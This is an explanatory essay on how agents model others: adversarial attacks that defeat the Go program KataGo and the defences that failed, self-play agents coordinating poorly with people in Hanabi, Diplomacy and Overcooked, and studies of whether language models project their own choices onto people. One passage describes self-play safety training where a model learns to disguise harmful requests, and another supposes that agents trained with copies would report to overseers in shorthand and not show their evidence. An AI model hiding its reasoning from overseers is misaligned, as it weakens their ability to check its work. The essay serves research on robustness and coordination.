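The last two figures are rough because each is based on 50 games. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, while the attacker made only 600 visits per move. Training this attacker took just under 14% of KataGo's computing budget and less than 2% as many games.

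The attacker is still a poor Go player. In over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is unexpected among strong players, whose results usually fit a single rating scale.

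The attacker's opponent model was wrong in games against people because it still predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the attack transfers poorly even from one version of KataGo to another. The attacker also modelled two other superhuman programs as KataGo, and it beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, which is still remarkable for a player of its standard.

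If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, perfect play averages zero. Over the 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, KataGo averaged 0.027 − 0.973, or about −0.95, close to the worst possible score of −1. An attacker's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often, but KataGo's average could fall by only about another 0.05. The guarantee that protects an equilibrium strategy doesn't cover KataGo.

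People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. For comparison, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest player, received a two-stone handicap and extra time in an official match against KataGo in 2026 to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

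### Three defences

In December 2022 David Wu, who created KataGo, began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. Within months the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo's raw network, and none when KataGo used substantial search. Wang and colleagues then extended the attacker's training by about half, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The new attack still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

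Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring points. The new program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

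All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
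| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from an attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training the victim. The separately trained ring attacker took less than 5%, but it won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits.

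The defences did work against attacks KataGo had already faced. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every earlier attacker, given a modest amount of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder to defend against an opponent who can train a new one.

KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but the vision transformer also played well until someone trained an attacker against it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still discusses circular groups as a problem for Go programs.

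### Is the opponent model to blame?

KataGo's weakness is already in its network before any search begins. Without search, KataGo plays a move its policy head suggests and doesn't predict replies, and it lost all 1,048 games played this way. Self-projection, in which KataGo's search neglects fatal moves like the refutation in the earlier example because KataGo would not play them itself, therefore can't explain those losses.

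A wrong prediction could still explain why more search doesn't remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But attackers trained against deeper search set deeper traps. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

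Either low priors for the attacker's best moves or wrong values for the positions that follow would produce this pattern. One could separate these causes by giving KataGo's search the attacker's policy at the attacker's nodes and leaving everything else unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran the reverse test on five winning positions that the attacker lost because it modelled KataGo as having no search. Simulating 10 visits of KataGo's search corrected two of the five mistakes, and 100,000 visits corrected all of them. The attacker thus loses games because of errors in its opponent model. KataGo may well do so too, but the test of its opponent model is missing.

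The value head also forecasts the result as if the opponent were a copy of KataGo, which may do further harm. If a copy playing the attacker's side would not attack the ring, a forecast of 99% would be correct for self-play but useless against this attacker. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having a copy of KataGo take over the attacker's side in these positions.

### Rare positions or a blind network?

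Wu's own explanation combines the training data with the design of the network. He gave it in 2023 in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To judge whether a group is safe, a player must know how many liberties it has. A convolutional network can count them by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours, layer by layer. If the group branches like a tree, every path ends and the total is right. In a large ring, the running total can keep circulating, so that a ring with five liberties is counted as having ten or fifteen and looks safe.

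A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which would use more of the network. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely penalises the shortcut. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that many of these rings survive anyway, in which case the wrong count still leads to the right conclusion. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

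There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. In a position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. Many KataGo versions evaluated the edited position very differently. The difference was clearest in a few channels of the network's layer 26, which Wu's extra training had also altered.

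Convolution is less clearly to blame. The vision transformer does not need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, yet it lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. The original attacker, without retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The attacker's own network is also convolutional and uses about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's for each position, yet it evaluates rings well enough to win. Convolution might still make the problem worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 of Wang and colleagues' existing games, and existing attacks are easier to stop than new ones.

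The shortage of data is the better-supported explanation. Starting fewer than one in a thousand training games from ring positions was enough to stop the original attacker. A theory about rings can't explain the pass and gift attacks, which involve no rings, but all three attacks might be explained by positions that were rare or absent in KataGo's self-play. In the pass attack, the attacker's network predicted the final score almost exactly from positions where KataGo's prediction was wrong by over 200 points, and the two networks differed mainly in the games they were trained on.

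More data has not fully fixed the problem, though. KataGo went through nine rounds of training against ring attacks and still lost to the next one. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind the attack asked whether the network or the self-play was at fault, and a commenter replied that it could be both. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in the top left corner, then forget this while learning to avoid them in the top right, where the attacker has moved. Something like that change of location happened when Wang and colleagues' attacker moved its ring to the side of the board. There is less evidence of forgetting, since KataGo kept beating its earlier attackers in the nine-round experiment. It lacked a general idea of a ring that would carry over to the next variation, which people pick up quickly.

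With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. They suggest that training against an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration and leave the program with a way of judging groups that works only in games between copies. This fits the evidence well. A copy that considers rings safe will not try to capture one, so neither side learns that rings can be captured. On this account, the weakness comes mainly from training against a copy, and less from predicting during a game that the opponent will play like one.

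The idea that self-play causes the vulnerability remains a conjecture, because every program in these experiments learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might do better. They recommend trying training against a varied population of opponents. If a program as strong as KataGo were trained that way and still lost to a new attacker trained with little compute, self-play would no longer be the obvious explanation.

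## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves make poor partners for people?

It took a specially trained attacker to expose KataGo's weakness, but in games where the players share a reward, an agent trained by self-play can fail even with an ordinary person who is trying to help it.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who abandons an equilibrium strategy can't push the agent's result below the value of the game. That guarantee depends on the players having opposite interests. Let u(x, y) now be a reward that both players receive. At an equilibrium, the partner can't raise it by changing strategy alone, so

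u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every strategy y.

This reverses the earlier inequality. A partner who plays differently from the copy can never improve the team's result and may make it far worse.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a small example of a zero-sum game and of a shared-reward game. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the human replies correctly, but the human replies incorrectly and both get 1 point, the worst outcome in the game.

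A team can also fail without anyone making a mistake. Many cooperative games have several equally good solutions, just as a country can drive on the left or on the right. Self-play settles on one convention, and a new partner may have learned another. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, add that cooperation removes the pressure to explore. Once two copies have a convention that works, neither gains by trying a different one alone. In a competitive game, by contrast, each copy keeps gaining by finding the other's weaknesses.

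### The lever game

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever without talking and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, an agent learns to pull one of the 1-point levers because its copy will pull the same one, but which of the nine it learns is a matter of chance. Two agents trained separately will match one time in nine. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out, but agents trained by self-play never learn to pull it.

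Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training. To achieve it, Hu and colleagues changed the training objective. If J(π₁, π₂) is the team's expected reward, self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π). Their method, Other-Play, maximises

E[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries, the changes of name that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers and leaves the tenth alone.

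| Policy | Reward with an exact copy | Expected reward with a relabelled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same 1-point lever | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-Play still trains the agent with a copy that has the same skill and the same kind of plan, but the agent can no longer rely on the copy to make the same arbitrary choices. This may even be too cautious for working with people, who share many habits in how they choose between names. For example, most people who had to match a stranger's choice of "heads" or "tails" would probably say heads, but Other-Play treats the two words as interchangeable.

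### Conventions in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a harder test. Two players build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, and score a point per card, up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. To give a hint, a player points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three misplayed cards end the game. Relabelling the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play can use these relabellings as its symmetries.

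Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and paired them up:

| Training | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one badly matched pair of self-play agents, the first used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Training an agent to predict whether its own cards are playable pushes it to rely on facts about the cards. This prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play did.

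Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

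### Off-belief learning

Other-Play doesn't rule out every private convention. One of its Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are shuffled.

Such codes depend on how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. A self-play agent can treat a hint as evidence of the situation in which it would have given that hint itself. By Bayes's rule, it should weight each hand h that it might be holding as follows:

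P(h | what it has seen) ∝ P(h) × π(partner's past moves | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy, so this is self-projection. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces π with a fixed policy π₀ to interpret past moves. At first, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player is equally likely to give a hint whichever of the possible hands the agent holds, so the last factor drops out, and a hint of "green" means only that the card is green. For future moves, the agent still treats its partner as a copy, assuming that both players will follow the policy it is learning.

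A toy game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. She can signal to him with a lamp, which loses no points, remove the barrier, which loses the team 5 points, or quit, which earns 1 point. If she doesn't quit, Bob can either guess the animal or quit. A right guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and quitting earns half a point. Self-play agents learn to use the lamp. They score 10 with themselves, but when separately trained agents are paired, about half of the pairs disagree on what the lamp means and score −10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with one another every time.

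Similarly, an agent that reports to an overseer can either use shorthand that a copy of itself would understand or do the extra work of showing the evidence. Training with copies would favour the shorthand, though nobody has tested this with Hanabi agents.

Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure, using each finished policy as the next π₀. Second-level agents interpret past moves as those of a sensible player who shares useful facts, and each later level interprets them as moves by the level below. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 when paired with themselves and 23.76 with separately trained agents. With a bot trained to imitate human games, they scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play agents. The test used no live players, and the bot can't adapt to its partner as a person would.

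### Anchoring the search to human play

Other-Play and off-belief learning need no human data. Researchers at Meta did use human data in their work on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The players reveal their orders simultaneously and can support one another's units. Only one can win outright, but players rarely get far without allies. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

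Meta's agent DORA learned Diplomacy from scratch by playing against copies of itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version, which is zero-sum, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except its copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that DORA predicted people's orders correctly only 29.1% of the time.

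Their own method, piKL, chooses the policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected reward, given what the other players do. The anchor policy τ is a network trained to imitate human games, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, the solution is

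π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people in some position support an ally 80% of the time and attack her 20% of the time, and the search values support at 0.3 and attack at 0.4. With λ = 1, the policy attacks 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it nearly always attacks. The program computes a policy this way for every player and repeats the calculation as the other players' policies change.

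With λ at 0.1, the search predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. In chess, adding anchored search to the strongest Maia network raised the share of human moves it predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%. Search makes an engine's play less human when it starts from the engine's own policy, but a little search from a policy that imitates people resembles human thinking.

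In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this search into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It models the players as a mixture of types, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it chooses its own orders with the lowest value. It therefore models the others as playing more like people than it does. But it still predicts their orders using its own estimates of what each order is worth, so it partly projects its own judgment onto them.

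Another agent started from the imitation network but gradually drifted away from human conventions as it trained by ordinary self-play, whereas Diplodocus stayed anchored to the imitation network throughout training.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the machine. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the available score and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA came 32nd with an average of 13%, slightly below the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give. An agent trained only to beat the imitation network averaged 23%, and 50 games per agent were too few to tell whether Diplodocus was better. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck.

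Later in 2022, Meta combined this kind of planning with a language model in Cicero, which played the full game, including written negotiation. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

### Overcooked

Players in Diplomacy are rivals as well as allies. To study cooperation alone, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. There are five layouts:

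- Cramped Room, where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- Coordination Ring, where they have to agree on a direction around a loop.
- Forced Coordination, where neither can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round.

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and trained two imitation networks on separate halves of the data. The first network became the training partner for a new agent, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even the first network. The agent trained with the first network did considerably better. An agent trained with the stand-in itself also scored far above the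 self-play agents, so the stand-in's poor play can't explain all of their drop in score.

The clearest case of self-projection was a planning program. It computed the best joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, observed what the partner did and planned again. However often the partner departed from the plan, each new plan still assumed that the partner would follow it. Much of the program's loss in performance seemed to come from assuming that a slower partner would move with perfect efficiency.

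Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents on three layouts and about the same as the best of them on the other two. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was significant (p = 0.01) after Carroll and colleagues removed games in which people made no attempt to cooperate, but not with those games included (p = 0.06).

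The effect was weaker with people than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to its usual route even when a person was standing in the way and going around would have taken only one more move, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, the agent kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it waited by the top pot for a soup while the person was filling the bottom one.

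Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's policy to predict what people did in these games. The self-play policies predicted badly and the imitation networks fairly well, which supports the view that self-play agents fail because they expect a partner like themselves. But unlike the planner, these agents don't calculate their partner's next move. Their networks go straight from the situation to an action, and the assumption about the partner is implicit because training rewarded the actions that worked with that partner.

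### Partners of varied skill

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many different partners instead of a copy of itself. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, which gives a range of conventions, and saves each one untrained, half trained and fully trained, which gives a range of skill. It then trains a new agent with these 96 partners. Because the partners are frozen, they can't learn the new agent's habits, so it has to adapt to theirs.

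Training with the half-trained and untrained partners made the agent much better at working with others. When it played with a stand-in for a person, its team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left those partners out of training. When it played with a partner that acted at random, its team made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0 without them.

In a study with 114 people, the new agent made more deliveries with its human partners than either self-play agents or an agent trained with a human model. The human model was based on only five recorded games per layout, half of them held back for testing, so the comparison is weak evidence of what plentiful human data could achieve. People also preferred the new agent to all the others, although the preference over the agent trained with the human model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). In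 kitchens with two pots, the new agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

*On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) compared half-trained agents with human beginners in Overcooked and found that they behave very differently. A person who is new to the game at least knows that the soup has to reach the counter, which an untrained network does not. Fictitious Co-Play therefore probably works because no single convention suits all 96 partners and the agent has to watch what each one does, rather than because half-trained partners resemble beginners. That may help less when a person has a habit that none of the 96 shares.

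### Many kitchens, one copy

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn many layouts, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with their method, cross-environment cooperation. The agent still trains only with an exact copy of itself, but the kitchen changes, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. A rule such as "go to the third cell from the left" is useless in the next kitchen, but getting out of a partner's way helps in nearly all of them.

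Eighty people played with the agents on two layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent had never seen either layout, while the other agents had trained on them. It still scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains a separate network to predict them. On 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or E3T on a single layout scored zero, even with partners trained in the same way.

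This result suggests that training with a copy does most of its harm when the setting is also fixed, because two copies can then succeed by memorising a routine. All the kitchens have the same rules and goal, though, so the result doesn't show that varying the setting is enough in general. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also trains agents on generated kitchens, 6,000 of them, but tests them with a program tuned to imitate people.

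People in Jha and colleagues' study rated the cross-environment agents as the best partners, although E3T scored higher. They found these agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that this adaptability also lowered the agents' scores, because an agent that adapts to a person will go along with even a poor plan, and the team then delivers less soup.

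## Do language models predict people's choices from their own?

Game-playing agents learn about others only by playing, and in self-play the others are copies of themselves. A language model starts from text by millions of different people. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word of each document, whether that is a legal brief, a ransom note or a child's letter to a grandmother. The model hardly has a self to project onto these writers at that stage. It would also predict their words badly if it assumed that they all think alike, so pretraining works against self-projection.

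During post-training, developers train a language model to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant, and often reward it for solving problems step by step. The model then has typical choices and a typical way of reasoning, and both could affect its predictions about other people.

Some developers now add self-play. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both sides of a safety game, using the same weights for both roles, as AlphaZero did. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Another model judges the answer, and the game is zero-sum. If training reached an equilibrium, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely by the judge's standard, but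 the defeats of KataGo, which also trained through self-play, show how far the method can fall short of such a guarantee.

The method produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. It also improved the defender's robustness on one benchmark by 65.5% compared with training against fixed attacks. So practice against itself helped the model resist attacks it had not written. The defender could still predict that people would attack as it would, but the experiments did not test this.

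### Predicting gamblers

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked models both what a person would choose and what they would choose themselves. It used 9,831 problems from a public dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. Every problem offers two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both of these gambles have an expected value of $5. A simple standard of rationality is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

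The models were all from 2024. They either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how closely their answers followed the expected-value rule:

| Model | Predictions, no reasoning | Own choices, no reasoning | Predictions, with reasoning | Own choices, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
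| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

In every row, the model's predictions of people's choices follow the rule about as closely as its own choices do. But even with reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual choices was only 0.46 to 0.64.

The people are the same in every row, but the predictions vary with the model making them. This looks like projection, but models that assume people are rational would produce the same table. A model that is better at arithmetic will find the higher expected value more often, both for itself and for an imagined rational person. The gambles on which a model itself chooses badly could distinguish the two explanations, but the published correlations don't show whether its errors fall on the same gambles in both tasks.

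The prompts also encouraged the models to assume rationality, since both described the choice as made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". They were otherwise almost identical, so a model may have just done the same calculation both times.

A small control experiment counts against pure projection. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of men and women of various ages, and of a monkey. With reasoning, its predictions correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.96 to 0.97 for people and 0.87 for the monkey. GPT-4o therefore adjusted its predictions somewhat for who was choosing, but it still predicted that a monkey would follow expected value far more closely than people do. Its predictions for the monkey also matched real people's choices better than its predictions for people did (0.63 compared with about 0.54).

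### Reasoning backwards from a choice

In a second experiment, the models had to infer what people like from what they choose. Someone who picks a single black sweet over a bag of four other colours has shown a stronger liking for black than someone who had only one bag to choose from. The rational account of such inferences starts from the probability of choosing bag j,

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

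where Uⱼ is the total value of the sweets in bag j to the person choosing, and the sum runs over all the bags on offer. Bayes's rule then shows which values would make the observed choice likely.

In earlier research, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated with the rational account at 0.98. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, its rankings correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational account (0.74 at best).

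The models thus predict, as people do, that others will choose rationally, although people often don't. Liu and colleagues suggest that training could cause this, either because editors remove mistakes from published text or because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that fit their own expectations of others. Neither explanation requires the model to predict people's choices from its own.

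People also do more than project their own choices onto others in this task. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that people expect others to share their attitude to risk but in a weaker form, closer to choosing by expected value. Nobody has collected people's predictions for the gambles in the 2024 tests, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o predicts worse than an ordinary person would.

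### Newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work mostly measures what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains when they have no explicit instructions on how to choose, so the right-hand column of the table would probably look similar today. It is less certain whether newer models still predict that people choose the same way.

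Capable models are not rational about everything, either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to four families of models. In one pair of questions, a person first imagines receiving $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. She then imagines receiving $2,000 instead and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

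On six questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judgements of probability, the larger and more advanced models tended to answer correctly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right and Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. If models do predict people's choices from their own, they should therefore predict preferences fairly well, because their own answers resemble people's, but overrate people's grasp of probability.

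### False consensus in language models

Projection should be easier to see in questions that have no best answer, because assuming that people are rational doesn't predict what they will choose. Choi and colleagues gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the stories that Ross and colleagues had used to measure the false consensus effect in students. Each model answered as 40 invented students, split evenly between Koreans and Americans and between men and women.

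Left to choose freely, the models were too uniform for the usual comparison. GPT-4, for instance, contested the traffic fine all 40 times. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the estimates under the two assigned choices:

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students in 1977 |
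|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign a release for a supermarket advertisement | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against money for space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Each model showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories. The models' gaps averaged about 11 points, compared with 19 for the students. Only Mixtral's gap in the supermarket story exceeded 33 points, the gap justified by Dawes's calculation for someone with no other information.

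These gaps may not involve the model's own view. Any student's decision to sign is some evidence about other students, so a model could use it in the same way if the prompt attributed the decision to a stranger. Krueger and Clement's comparison between a person's own answer and a stranger's would be easy to repeat with a language model.

When free to choose, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral contested the fine every time. Yet whichever option the researchers assigned them, they estimated on average that between 57% and 70% of people would pay it, so their own preference can't have been the main source of that estimate. In the space story, however, the more often a model voted for the money, the more support it predicted from others. Four models would line up this way by chance once in 24 times, so this is only a hint of projection.

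Changes to the prompt had large effects. Adding an argument for the assigned option raised GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story from 8 points to 20, and adding an argument for the other option changed it to −10. But adding irrelevant text also raised it to nearly 20, which suggests that the estimates were not very stable. Asking the models to reason first usually reduced the gap. GPT-4's gap in the space story fell from 20 points to 0.3. When Claude 3 Opus reasoned and then reconsidered, its gap in the supermarket story fell from 25 points to 2, although the same procedure tripled GPT-4's.

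Reasoning therefore tended to weaken false consensus here, while in the gambling study it made the models overestimate people's rationality more. This is some evidence that the two errors have different causes, and that the gambling result comes more from models assuming people are rational than from models projecting their own choices onto people.

### Guessing what others will guess

Economists have a well-known game for measuring how much reasoning a player expects from others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is 22. In general, a player who reasons k steps guesses

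50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gives 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on towards 0. Economists call such a player level k. She expects everyone else to stop one step before she does, so her guess reveals her opponent model. If all players reasoned without limit, and knew that the others did too, they would all choose 0.

Real players stop reasoning before they reach the equilibrium guess of zero. When Rosemarie Nagel asked students in 1995 to guess two-thirds of the average guess, their average was 36.7. When the target was half the average, it was 27.1.

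In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 scenarios from Nagel's and later experiments. The models answered each scenario 50 times. Their guesses were mostly lower than people's, and the researchers conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

That conclusion needs a correction, because the average human guess is the wrong yardstick. A player who predicts the crowd perfectly will guess well below its average. The best guesses against Nagel's students were about 24.5 in the two-thirds game and 13.5 in the half game. Dividing a model's guess by the target fraction gives the average it apparently expected:

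| | Expected average, two-thirds game | Expected average, half game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 4 |
| Nagel's students (actual average) | 37 | 27 |

In the two-thirds game, all five models overestimated the undergraduates' reasoning, though the GPT models did so only slightly. In the half game, the two GPT models underestimated it. Only Llama 4 Maverick treated the undergraduates as nearly perfect reasoners in both games.

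All five models guessed lower in a two-thirds game against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking than against people with low scores. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess was 8 against the high scorers and 28 against the low scorers. But the prompt also described the model as having "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education" as its opponents. A model that follows this instruction has to treat its opponents as like itself, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done so without that instruction.

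In two of the scenarios, the models predicted an opponent's choice when they didn't need to. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so choosing 0 can never lose. None of the models explained this. GPT-4o mini, for example, reasoned from 50 to 33 to 22 and chose 22.

Guesses also depend on the size of the model. When Llama models played the two-thirds game with Nagel's students as opponents, the average guess was 53 with 1 billion parameters, 34 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. The opponents were the same each time, so the differences came from the models, as they would under projection. However, a guess depends on the player's arithmetic as well as its prediction about others. A guess of 53 is right only if the others average about 80, so the smallest model was probably not reasoning about them.

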